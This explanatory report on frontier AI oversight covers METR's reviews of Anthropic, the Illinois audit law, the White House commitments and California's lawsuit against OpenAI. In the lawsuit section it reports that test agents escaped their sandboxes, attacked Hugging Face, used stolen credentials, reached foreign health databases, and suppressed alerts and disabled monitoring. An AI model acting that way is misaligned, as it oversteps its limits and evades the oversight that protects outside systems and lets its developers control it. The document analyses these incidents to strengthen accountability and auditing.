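METR's May review examined Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic based this claim partly on an internal survey about the use of Opus 4.6. METR objected that the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

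Anthropic's summary of the survey counted one missing answer as a negative one. Suppose that in a hypothetical survey, all 15 participating employees seemed to say that the model could not replace a researcher. The 95 percent upper bound on the share of such employees who would disagree is about 18 percent. If one of the 15 had left the answer blank and would have disagreed, the bound would rise to about 28 percent. Neither figure supports a risk of "very low", so the small sample is a larger problem than the miscount. But a reader who had only Anthropic's summary could not have noticed the miscount.

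METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based only on the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. Anthropic then prepared changes to the report, but METR still found the support inadequate in its updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

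The conclusion was probably true, but much of the evidence that convinced METR did not yet exist when Anthropic reached it. This matters because Anthropic repeats the assessment for more capable models. A small survey with coarse answers might have given the same reassuring result for a model that could automate research. If so, the method would fail on the first model for which the answer mattered, and its earlier correct ratings would have made people too confident in it.

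### The early-warning threshold

Anthropic's policy has two tests for automated AI research, and a model crosses the threshold if it meets either. One is whether models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. In August, Model 2 diagnosed 62.8 percent of a set of difficult problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85 percent.

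The other test is whether AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research. If better methods and more computing power together normally make AI training 9 times as effective each year, doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one, making training 9 × 9 = 81 times as effective. Anthropic treats a doubling as an early warning that progress may accelerate much more. In August it believed that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled the rate of progress.

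In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible, since a warning should come before the danger. The disagreement over the threshold matters because, under Anthropic's policy, crossing it is one of two conditions that make an outside review compulsory, and Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed it. A developer that wrongly decides a model has not crossed the threshold can therefore also remove the requirement for an outside check on that decision.

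Anthropic had revised the definition on 8 July, one week before the coverage date, to clarify that a steady rate of progress does not count, even if progress would be much slower without AI. If research became harder and progress would have slowed to a factor of 3 a year, but AI kept it at 9, the threshold would not be crossed. Anthropic excludes steady progress because it wants to detect runaway acceleration, and a steady trend might simply continue. That is a sensible purpose, and Mowshowitz did not object to the new wording itself. But AI could come to do most of a laboratory's research without crossing the threshold, and a change made so close to an assessment invites suspicion even if the reasons are good.

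### What redaction costs the reader

METR published its November review together with its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

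This reason is partly convincing, because one of the dangers under review is AI progress that is too fast. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and a reader cannot tell which motive led to a particular redaction. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are.

METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. This makes the redactions a greater loss, because readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty, and experts who might interpret the evidence differently cannot examine it.

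Redaction can also make the public evidence more reassuring than the full record. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, which led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public knows this only because Anthropic did not redact their statement about it.

Anthropic's policy sets stricter terms for compulsory reviews. The reviewer would receive a report with almost no redactions, and would have to publish an opinion on whether the redactions in the public version were justified and whether they affected any disagreement. The reviewer could publish any criticism that did not reveal confidential information. Anthropic could offer these terms for every risk report without waiting for a model to cross the threshold.

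Anthropic must give the unredacted report to at least 200 employees. Until July, its policy entitled all staff with regular clearance to this version, but they now get one with minimal redactions. The employees who receive the unredacted report can object if the public version is misleading, but they work for the company under review, and many may have helped write the report.

Anthropic could also release redacted evidence after a delay. Details of how it trained a model in July will probably be much less useful to competitors two years later. Outsiders could then check how well METR had judged the evidence that only it could see, although the release would come too late to help anyone decide whether the current models are safe.

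## Outside audits of frontier developers: the Illinois law and the 2026 commitments

Anthropic chose to let METR review its risk reports, but from 2028 Illinois will require every large frontier developer to have an independent audit each year. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the audit duty a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York. In September 2026, six companies made a voluntary commitment to the White House to hire outside auditors.

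### Who needs an audit, and from when

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses California's definition of a large frontier developer, including the threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. A developer with $400 million in revenue needs no audit, even if its model is as capable as a larger competitor's.

Law firms describe the start dates differently. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 for both the framework and the audit. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, gives that date for "transparency reporting" and the audit, so a reader might conclude that no transparency report is due in 2027, but the act's wording settles whether one is.

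| Duty | Start |
|---|---|
| File a disclosure statement with the state | 1 January 2027 |
| Transparency reports, incident reports, protection of whistleblowers | No separate date, so 1 January 2027, when the act takes effect |
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | 1 January 2028 |
| Retain an auditor every year | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, if that is later |

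A large developer's transparency report must summarise the risk assessments it made under its framework, but Illinois does not require a framework until 2028. A developer might therefore argue that it has nothing to summarise in 2027. That argument would be weak for any company that already has a framework to comply with California's law.

The act requires a developer to retain an auditor every year but does not set a deadline for finishing the audit or specify the period the audit must cover. A developer that signs a contract in December 2028 might not publish its first report until well into 2029.

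### The auditor's competence, independence and access

An auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm that works with such specialists could qualify, as could a research group with no accountants. The act does not license auditors or expressly allow the state to reject a developer's choice of auditor.

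The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but others are unclear because the act does not define "financial interest". For example, an audit firm whose pension fund owns shares in Google could not tell from the text whether it may audit Google.

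The act also doesn't expressly stop auditors from selling their audit clients advice on the clients' frameworks. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from selling it other services. After Enron collapsed, Congress banned auditors of listed companies from selling many such services to their audit clients and created a regulator to inspect the auditors. Illinois has no equivalent of either measure for AI audits.

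The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the act. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict notes and copies. These restrictions make theft less likely, but an auditor without copies will struggle to show later how it reached a conclusion. The act does not mention staff interviews or tests of the model, so an auditor who wants them would have to argue that the duty to provide access covers them.

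### What the public and the state will see

The auditor's report must describe whether the developer "substantially complied" with the section of the act on frameworks, transparency reports and related duties. It must explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority. The report must list the people who took part, their conflicts of interest, the methods they used and the kinds of information they reviewed. The lead auditor must sign it.

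The compulsory audit does not directly cover incident reporting or whistleblower protection, because they are in other sections of the act. The auditor would examine how the developer's framework deals with incidents, but would not have to check whether the developer told the state about every reportable incident within 72 hours. A developer could ask for this check in the same contract.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. As in California, the developer chooses the redactions and must justify them. The law expressly entitles the two authorities only to a redacted version. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five more years, so the attorney general could seek it in a lawsuit.

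A large developer that has no audit, or does not follow its own framework, faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. If an audit cost $2 million, a developer could save money in the first year by skipping it and paying the maximum fine. Bad publicity would probably deter a well-known company more than the fine would. The act sets no penalty for an auditor who does careless work.

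The act requires large developers to pay a share of the cost of administering it, so the agency can hire staff to read the reports without waiting for money from the legislature.

### How an audit might run

Suppose an auditor examines how Brannoch, the invented developer that tested its model on 60 volunteers, followed its framework in 2028. The auditor first needs criteria, meaning statements that records can confirm or refute. Brannoch's framework contains these four promises:

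1. We test the final version of every model for help with biological weapons before we release it.
2. The safety officer approves every release in writing beforehand.
3. A named manager approves each person's access to unreleased model weights.
4. We consult outside experts where appropriate.

The auditor can check the first three promises. The fourth is too vague to break, because Brannoch decides what is appropriate. American accountants' standards for this kind of work require criteria to be objective and measurable, among other things. An auditor following them should decline to give a conclusion on the fourth promise and explain why in the report, which would be more useful to readers than marking it as kept.

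Brannoch released four model versions during the year, so the auditor next examines all four. The company also granted access to unreleased weights 600 times, and the auditor checks a random sample of 60 of these grants, drawn from the access system's log. If 30 of the 600 grants lacked approval, the sample would have about a 96 percent chance of including at least one of them, compared with about 47 percent if only six lacked approval.

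The auditor finds that two of the 60 grants lack approval. That suggests about 20 unapproved grants in the whole year, though the true number could plausibly be from a few to more than 60. The auditor looks at what those two people did with the weights, since a missing approval is more serious for someone who copied a model to a laptop than for someone who never logged in. The auditor also finds that the safety officer signed the approval for the September release two days after it went out.

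Brannoch explains that the safety officer had approved the September release orally. Because the act does not define "substantially complied", an auditor could treat the late signature as a clerical error or, since nobody can now show that the review came before the release, as a material deviation.

Financial auditors have four standard conclusions. They can give a clean opinion, a qualified opinion that is clean except for a stated matter, an adverse opinion, or no opinion because they lacked evidence. Illinois does not prescribe these forms, but an auditor could borrow the second:

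> Brannoch substantially complied with its framework in 2028, except that it could not show that its safety officer had approved the September release in advance. Two of the 60 access grants we examined also lacked approval.

Accountants also distinguish reasonable assurance, a high level of confidence that the conclusion is right, from limited assurance, where the auditor does less work and reports only that it found nothing wrong. The act does not specify which it requires. A buyer or journalist comparing two developers' reports should first check which level each report provides, since a clean report after three weeks of reading documents is much weaker evidence than one after three months of testing controls.

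### Following a framework and having a good one

Brannoch could pass this audit with a poor framework. The auditor compares the company's conduct with its promises, and the company wrote the promises.

| Promise | Did Brannoch keep it? | Is the promise good enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Add safeguards if the model at least doubles a novice's chance of success | Yes, the study found a factor of 1.7 | Doubtful, because the true factor could be 3.8 and the study had only 60 volunteers |
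| A manager approves access to the weights | Mostly, in 58 of 60 cases | Doubtful if one manager handles 600 requests a year |
| Consult outside experts where appropriate | Impossible to determine | No, it commits Brannoch to nothing |

The Illinois audit addresses the middle column. Under the act, the auditor recommends how the developer can improve its compliance, but does not have to judge whether the limit of 2 protects anyone. Brannoch could get a cleaner report next year by weakening its promises. It would have to publish the change with a justification, which critics could notice, but the auditor would then measure the company against the weaker promises.

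METR's reviews of Anthropic address the last column. In October, METR concluded that the risk was low but that the evidence for this was inadequate. A report on whether Anthropic had followed its own policy would not include that conclusion. A compliance auditor could, however, find an unsigned approval that METR had no reason to look for.

Illinois could require auditors to give a separate opinion, with no legal consequence, on whether a developer's framework is adequate. An auditor who has spent months with the evidence is better placed to judge this than almost anyone else outside the developer. The field has no agreed standard for adequacy, so each auditor would apply its own views, and developers could choose a lenient one. That is a fair reason not to attach a fine to the auditor's opinion, but a weaker reason to leave the opinion out of a compulsory audit.

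### Four levels of assurance

"Independent audit" can mean a short review of documents or a long investigation with access to almost everything. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that works on this problem. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, he and his colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit deserves.

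An AAL-1 audit examines particular systems for a limited time with limited access to confidential information. Brundage and colleagues regard this as roughly the best the industry does now. At AAL-2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more, rely less on the company's own statements and look at the organisation as a whole. Audits at the two highest levels have to hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. AAL-4 involves continuous verification, and nobody yet knows how to do all of it.

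At the lower levels, Brannoch's auditor can accept the access log as genuine after a few checks. But to rule out deception, the auditor would have to show that nobody at Brannoch could have edited the log, or that no copy of the weights existed on computers the log didn't cover.

The Illinois act does not specify an assurance level. An auditor could use its right to unredacted material to work at AAL-2, while one with a small budget could meet much of what the act requires with something closer to AAL-1. Auditors cannot reach the highest levels under the act, because they depend largely on what the developer gives them. If auditors stated a level in every report, readers would not have to infer it from the methods section.

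### What six companies promised the White House

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with President Trump. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, list the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, the chip company Nvidia, and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which both signed the EU code, were not among them.

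The companies promised strong internal controls, staff with enough authority to keep models from hacking other systems, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. News reports differ on what the external auditor should examine. Rugaber and colleagues write that it would assess whether the company's controls work. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes an assessment of whether AI systems work as their designers intended. The second task is much larger, since a company's approval process might work perfectly while its model still behaves in ways nobody intended.

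In early December the companies agreed dates with the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| What each company promised | Due by the end of |
|---|---|
| A team of its own staff that watches over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | December 2026 |
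| A public plan, with dates, for technical safety measures | December 2026 |
| In-house minimum standards for these measures | January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent directors (a goal, not a firm promise) | January 2027 |

The commitments are voluntary, including their dates. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no means of enforcement, and that "morally binding" was Trump's own description. Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force has no statutory authority. A company that misses a date risks embarrassment and perhaps the loss of the administration's goodwill. Lying about an audit could also be illegal, because California bans materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and Illinois will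 too.

Oddly, each company has to hire an auditor a month before it needs to have the minimum standards that the auditor would presumably check. The early start lets the auditor point out vague wording while the company can still change it. But an auditor who helps to draft the standards in January will find it harder to criticise them in July. The audit has no completion deadline, so a company could keep every December promise without any auditor ever finishing a report.

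Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that he was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on technology and society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the commitment a start. According to its text, the steps may later become law.

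Experience partly supports the sceptics, since the White House collected voluntary commitments from AI companies in 2023 without creating any way to monitor them. But promises with deadlines are easier to check than the undated ones made in September, and by February 2027 anyone will be able to ask each company to name its auditor.

### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic has also embedded METR staff in the company, which neither Illinois nor the White House requires. Embedded evaluators can learn things that employees left out of the files an auditor would read, such as a step that staff routinely skip or an undocumented dataset. They can also ask follow-up questions the same day, whereas the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had to reconstruct missing definitions from published papers.

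Auditors who share an office with a team may come to see its problems as the team does. They may also read so much confidential material that they can no longer explain their conclusions in public.

Access and publication are separate rights, so a developer can grant a reviewer broad access but restrict what it publishes, or the reverse. Anthropic could have stopped METR's October review, whereas for the November review METR was free to disclose any redactions. The November terms are much better for readers because the company cannot secretly remove the basis for an awkward conclusion.

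As a further safeguard, the company and the evaluator could agree in advance on what the evaluator may always publish, such as its overall conclusion and whether the company refused a request for access. If Anthropic ended the arrangement early, the public would then at least learn that it had ended.

### Who can afford to disappoint the developer

All three arrangements leave the developer with power over the people who check it.

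| | Illinois audit | White House commitment | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the outsider | Developer | Company | Anthropic and METR, by agreement |
| Who pays | Developer, regardless of the result | Company | METR, mainly from donations |
| Who can end access | Developer, though it must retain an auditor each year | Company | Anthropic |
| Who controls publication | Developer redacts, but must publish | No publication date set | Anthropic, within agreed limits |

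Illinois bars a developer from paying its auditor more for a clean report, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year. The Gujarat experiment with pollution audits suggests a remedy. The state could assign auditors from an approved list and pay them from the fees it already collects from developers. An assigned auditor would know that it could not lose the client by writing a harsh report.

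Auditors can have ties to developers besides money. Few people understand both frontier models and how they fail, and many of them have worked for a developer or may want to. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, as did Brundage. An auditor who hopes for a job at Brannoch has a reason to be agreeable, and rules on fees cannot remove it. The act sets no waiting period between auditing a developer and joining it. It requires the report to list the auditor's staff, which would let outsiders trace such moves later if the names are not redacted.

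The shortage of specialists also limits how much auditors can do. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on one safety case from DeepMind. If a full audit of a developer took ten times as much work, annual audits of the six White House signatories would require 20 full-time specialists. That many exist, but developers also want to hire them and can pay more.

Auditors also have no common standard to follow. The Illinois law refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase that in the United States usually means the rules for auditing financial statements. Those rules give useful guidance on evidence, sampling and independence, but none on how to tell whether a model deliberately failed a test. Until there is a common standard for auditing AI developers, two auditors could examine the same developer and reach different conclusions without either making a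 mistake.

### How far METR can serve as a check

METR needs developers' permission to review them. If it judged a developer's risk unacceptable, it could not delay a release or fine anyone, and the developer could refuse to work with it again. Even an honest organisation might soften its language to keep its access. METR's reviews can also make a company look better than it should, because "METR agrees that the risk is low" is easier to repeat than METR's objections to the evidence.

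METR's record is partial evidence of its independence. It has publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the company's evidence and thresholds, which an organisation that mainly wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to do. But in each case METR agreed that the current risk was low, so nobody has yet seen whether it would keep its access and its right to publish if it concluded that a risk was high.

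Another complaint is that METR belongs to the same small community as the people it reviews and shares their assumptions about which dangers matter. It has concentrated on automated research and misalignment and has reviewed only some sections of Anthropic's risk reports, so its approval does not cover, for instance, the biological weapons section. The usual defence is that outsiders without this background would miss more. A financial auditor, for example, might never have asked whether a survey's answer options were too coarse to detect faster research. This defence is convincing for the sections METR knows well, and it also supports hiring a second reviewer with a different background for the rest.

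METR is also hard to hold responsible for its mistakes. Investors can sue a financial auditor who negligently approves false accounts, and a regulator can bar the auditor from the profession. A mistake could damage METR's reputation, which matters a good deal to a small nonprofit, but that would not compensate anyone harmed. Its reviews are therefore best treated as expert testimony about one company and cannot replace a mandatory audit.

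### Federal law and an industry standards body

Congress has not made outside audits compulsory. Duball describes Congress as deadlocked on AI legislation, which Trump continues to oppose. There have also been several attempts to stop states from passing their own AI laws, so a federal law could replace the Illinois audit requirement with a weaker one or remove it entirely.

Illinois has prepared for a federal system that is at least as strict. Its agency must designate federal laws, regulations or guidance that developers can follow instead of the act, provided that those rules require equivalent independent audits. The federal audits would have to cover incident reporting as well as risk assessments, which is more than Illinois's own compulsory audit covers. A developer that chose the federal rules and broke them would also violate the Illinois act. The September commitment cannot qualify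 because it does not require anything.

The task force's chair, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, may also allow industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Clayton used to chair the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees a self-regulatory organisation for stockbrokers. That organisation can fine or expel its members, and most brokers must join it to do business with the public.

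An industry body of AI developers could write the audit standard that Illinois lacks, and its members would know the technology. But unless a law required developers to follow the standard, one that disliked a rule could leave the body. The members would also share an interest in keeping the standard low, because they would be audited against it.

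## When safety claims are challenged in court: California against OpenAI

A court can examine a developer's safety claims even if no auditor has done so. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over AI agents that escaped from its tests and over what the company told the public about those tests. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models left the environment meant to contain them and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Hugging Face's security team then spent two weeks on repairs, according to Arntz's (2026) summary of the complaint, *OpenAI lost control of AI agents over 80 times, California alleges*.

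In August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the breach, according to *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026). Bonta opened an investigation in September. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) describes the subpoena that followed, which demanded details about the models' security and risks.

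*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm to chatbot users. California's suit mainly concerns models that OpenAI was still testing. Customers could not try these models, so they had little besides OpenAI's own statements to rely on.

### The assurances and policies in dispute

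California says OpenAI gave the public two kinds of misleading assurance. The company had said that it monitored its models robustly during development, and that it tested them in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) strong enough to stop them from breaking out and causing damage.

According to Arntz, the state alleges that OpenAI did not monitor the models' reasoning live in the relevant training and testing environments. Live monitoring makes it possible to stop an attack rather than only explain it in a later review. The California Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes the safeguards of its released products when it experiments with new models. If so, a customer who had seen ChatGPT refuse to help with hacking could not have inferred from that refusal how the agents in the tests would behave.

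Removing safeguards for a test can be justified, and the EU code calls for it in outside evaluations. But safety then depends entirely on the sandbox and the monitoring. California alleges that both were inadequate, and that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had already got out. A court would probably treat ignoring the signs differently from missing them. If staff saw the signs and carried on, the company knew that its assurances were wrong, whereas if nobody saw them, the monitoring was worse than the company believed.

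The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, one of which is public. *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted Headwaters Wire news report based on the complaint, identifies that policy as the Preparedness Framework. The framework calls for continuous, robust monitoring, which OpenAI allegedly failed to put in place. The earlier dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex depended on an ambiguous sentence in the same framework. This allegation should be easier to settle, because logs can show whether a monitor was running.

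### More than 80 losses of control

OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint. The public had read about only some of these cases. The complaint's examples include attacks on databases of software code, informational websites and OpenAI's own infrastructure, as well as access to foreign government databases with health information.

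The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state says OpenAI responded to the subpoenas with public information, blog posts, redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and only high-level descriptions of selected incidents. The investigators therefore had a total number of incidents but could not tell how serious most of them were.

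The total is hard to interpret without a definition of "lost control", which could cover anything from an agent that opened a forbidden web page to one that attacked a hospital. The number of tests is also missing, so the rate could be 1 in 125 (80 cases in 10,000 tests) or 1 in 12,500 (80 in a million). OpenAI could count only the cases it had noticed. Still, a reader who had been told that the sandboxes were secure would have wanted to know about even ten escapes.

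### Unfair competition and public nuisance

The suit rests on two parts of California law. The Unfair Competition Law bans unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices, as Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, explains. Vinyas (2026), in *Vinyas's Shortform*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, lists several ways in which OpenAI allegedly broke it:

- it created a public nuisance;
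- it made false or misleading statements about the safety of its models, and its agents used impersonation and stolen or false credentials;
- it developed highly capable models without safeguards to match the risk.

The second allegation matters most for documentation. "Fraudulent" has a broad meaning in this law. The state has to show that a statement was likely to deceive members of the public, but not that the company meant to deceive anyone, so an honest but careless sentence on a website can qualify.

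A public nuisance is an interference with the rights or property of a whole community, such as smoke from a factory. California argues that OpenAI's testing interferes with people's safe use of their computers. Courts disagree about how broadly nuisance law applies. In 2017, a California appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes although they knew of the danger. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply that state's nuisance law to opioid marketing. OpenAI's case is more like the factory example than either of these cases, because OpenAI was running the agents itself when they did the damage. The state may find it harder to show that a large enough community was affected. Hugging Face is one company, so the state also relies on the danger to everyone with a computer on the internet.

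California does not appear to be suing under SB 53, its law on frontier AI frameworks. The complaint's caption cites section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code (the Unfair Competition Law) and section 3494 of the Civil Code (public nuisance), and news reports of the suit mention no SB 53 claim. The state could in principle still use SB 53, because a business practice that breaks another statute can count as "unlawful" under section 17200.

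The Unfair Competition Law has no threshold for revenue or computing power, so the choice of law matters to companies far smaller than OpenAI. Caldmere, the 60-person firm with the insurance agent, could face a similar claim in California if it advertised that "a person approves every payment" without mentioning the emergency hotel payments.

### What the state wants from the court

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, give up profits from the disputed practices, end the alleged nuisance and pay civil penalties. Headwaters Wire reports the penalty as $2,500 per violation for each defendant. The named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit OpenAI Group.

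The total depends on what counts as one violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control against both defendants, the penalties would come to

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

If it instead counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions the agents took against Hugging Face, the total would be $88 million. It could also count misleading statements, or the people who read them. The order to change testing practices could cost OpenAI more than any of these sums, because it could slow the development of every new model.

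### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. Boone reports that Pusateri listed steps the company had taken since July, including publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening safeguards and creating a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals.

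| Question | California's allegation | OpenAI's public position |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agents break into Hugging Face? | Yes | Yes, OpenAI announced it on 21 July |
| Could OpenAI have foreseen it? | Yes, it tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment | The whole industry faces this challenge |
| Were the assurances misleading? | Yes, about both monitoring and isolation | No specific answer in Pusateri's statement |
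| Did OpenAI cooperate with the state? | No, it failed to comply substantially with the subpoena | It has engaged constructively and will continue to |

Only the break-in itself is common ground, and the rest of California's column remains unproven.

Pusateri has a point about the industry, since Anthropic's Claude models also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofits filed the *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs have to show that they lost money or property, so their suit may fail for reasons unrelated to the developers' conduct.

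The fact that other laboratories had the same problem could help OpenAI against the claim that its testing was unreasonable, but it is a poor defence of OpenAI's assurances about safety. If every laboratory knew that agents were hard to contain, OpenAI had more reason to qualify a statement that its sandboxes were secure. The improvements since July don't defend the assurances either, because they cannot make an earlier statement true. OpenAI might do better to argue that its statements were too general for anyone to rely on, or that they described its aims. Courts sometimes accept such arguments, which is unfortunate for readers because it rewards vague wording.

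### How to write an assurance that someone can check

Suppose Brannoch, the invented developer with the biological weapons study, has this sentence on its website:

> We continuously monitor our AI systems and test them in secure, isolated environments.

A customer may read the claim as a promise about everything Brannoch does, even though an engineer may have written it about one well-guarded laboratory. Nobody could test the claim as written. Brannoch can fix it in four steps.

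Brannoch has to decide whether "our AI systems" means released products, internal tests or both. These need separate statements because the safeguards differ. It also has to explain "monitor", because a customer might imagine a person at a screen. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch models under test, or on instructions that tell the models how to behave. Brannoch limits its statement to tests of hacking ability on unreleased models, where an AI monitor reads the agents' actions and written reasoning and alerts staff.

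The statement must have an owner who is responsible for keeping it true. The communications department can edit it but will not know when a monitor stops working. Brannoch picks its head of research security, who sees the alerts and can halt a test. She signs the statement every quarter, and nobody may publish a broader version without her approval.

Brannoch's current test checks whether the sandbox is sound, whether the monitor is on, and whether the monitor detects problems, because passing one check doesn't guarantee passing the next.

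- Before each test, a script inside the sandbox tries to reach 40 outside addresses. The test starts only if every attempt fails.
- Brannoch compares its list of tests with the monitor's logs. In the first quarter of 2027, the monitor ran in 9,412 of 9,600 tests, or 98 percent. A configuration error had switched it off in the other 188.
- In March, staff stage 100 escape attempts. The monitor raises an alert within ten minutes in 93 of them.

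The comparison with the logs takes the least effort of these checks and immediately shows that "continuously" was false. Based on the staged attempts, the catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 86 to 97 percent. Neither those attempts nor the 40 addresses cover escape routes that Brannoch's staff did not think of.

An engineer who finds that the monitor was off will usually fix it without updating the website. Brannoch therefore adds a field to its incident form, "Does this make a public statement wrong?", and any report marked "yes" goes to the head of research security the same day. Reports from outsiders also go to her that day, because a victim may notice an escape before the developer does. According to the complaint, OpenAI itself says it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. If the head of research security cannot show that the statement is still true, she has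 five working days to correct or withdraw it. The old version stays online with the reason for the change.

Brannoch can now publish this:

> This statement covers our tests of unreleased models' hacking ability from January to March 2027. It does not cover model training or released products. An AI monitor reads the agents' actions and written reasoning and alerts staff, who can stop the test. The monitor ran in 9,412 of 9,600 tests. A configuration error switched it off in the other 188, and we fixed the error on 9 February. In March the monitor caught 93 of 100 staged escape attempts within ten minutes. Before each test, we check that the agents cannot reach 40 outside addresses. This check may miss other routes. Our head of research security is responsible for this statement and will correct it within five working days of learning that it is wrong.

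An auditor or a court could check almost every sentence of this statement against a record, and it is much harder to attack as misleading. But it makes Brannoch look worse than a competitor that still promises continuous monitoring. It also creates a new legal risk, because if an agent later escapes and does damage, a plaintiff could use the 93 percent figure to argue that Brannoch knew about the gap.

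### Whether liability makes developers say less

That risk is the main reason for the worry that lawsuits over safety statements will lead developers to publish less. California has already used OpenAI's candour against it. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research that found more capable models harder to supervise. Boone reports that Bonta cites both in the complaint. A cautious lawyer at another developer might conclude that it is safest to publish nothing about monitoring.

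The worry is reasonable, but reassurances and disclosures of failure should be treated differently. The deception claim targets reassurances. A developer can avoid it by deleting the sentence about secure sandboxes, and the public loses nothing if that sentence was false. Disclosures of failure are more valuable to outsiders, and developers have a real incentive to withhold them because they can become evidence in a nuisance case. Silence gives only partial protection, since a state can subpoena the same records, but the dispute over OpenAI's subpoena suggests that this can be slow.

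The usual reply is to make disclosure mandatory, so that developers cannot choose to say nothing. SB 53 already requires large developers to publish frameworks and transparency reports, but these can still be vague, and incident reports go to the state rather than the public.

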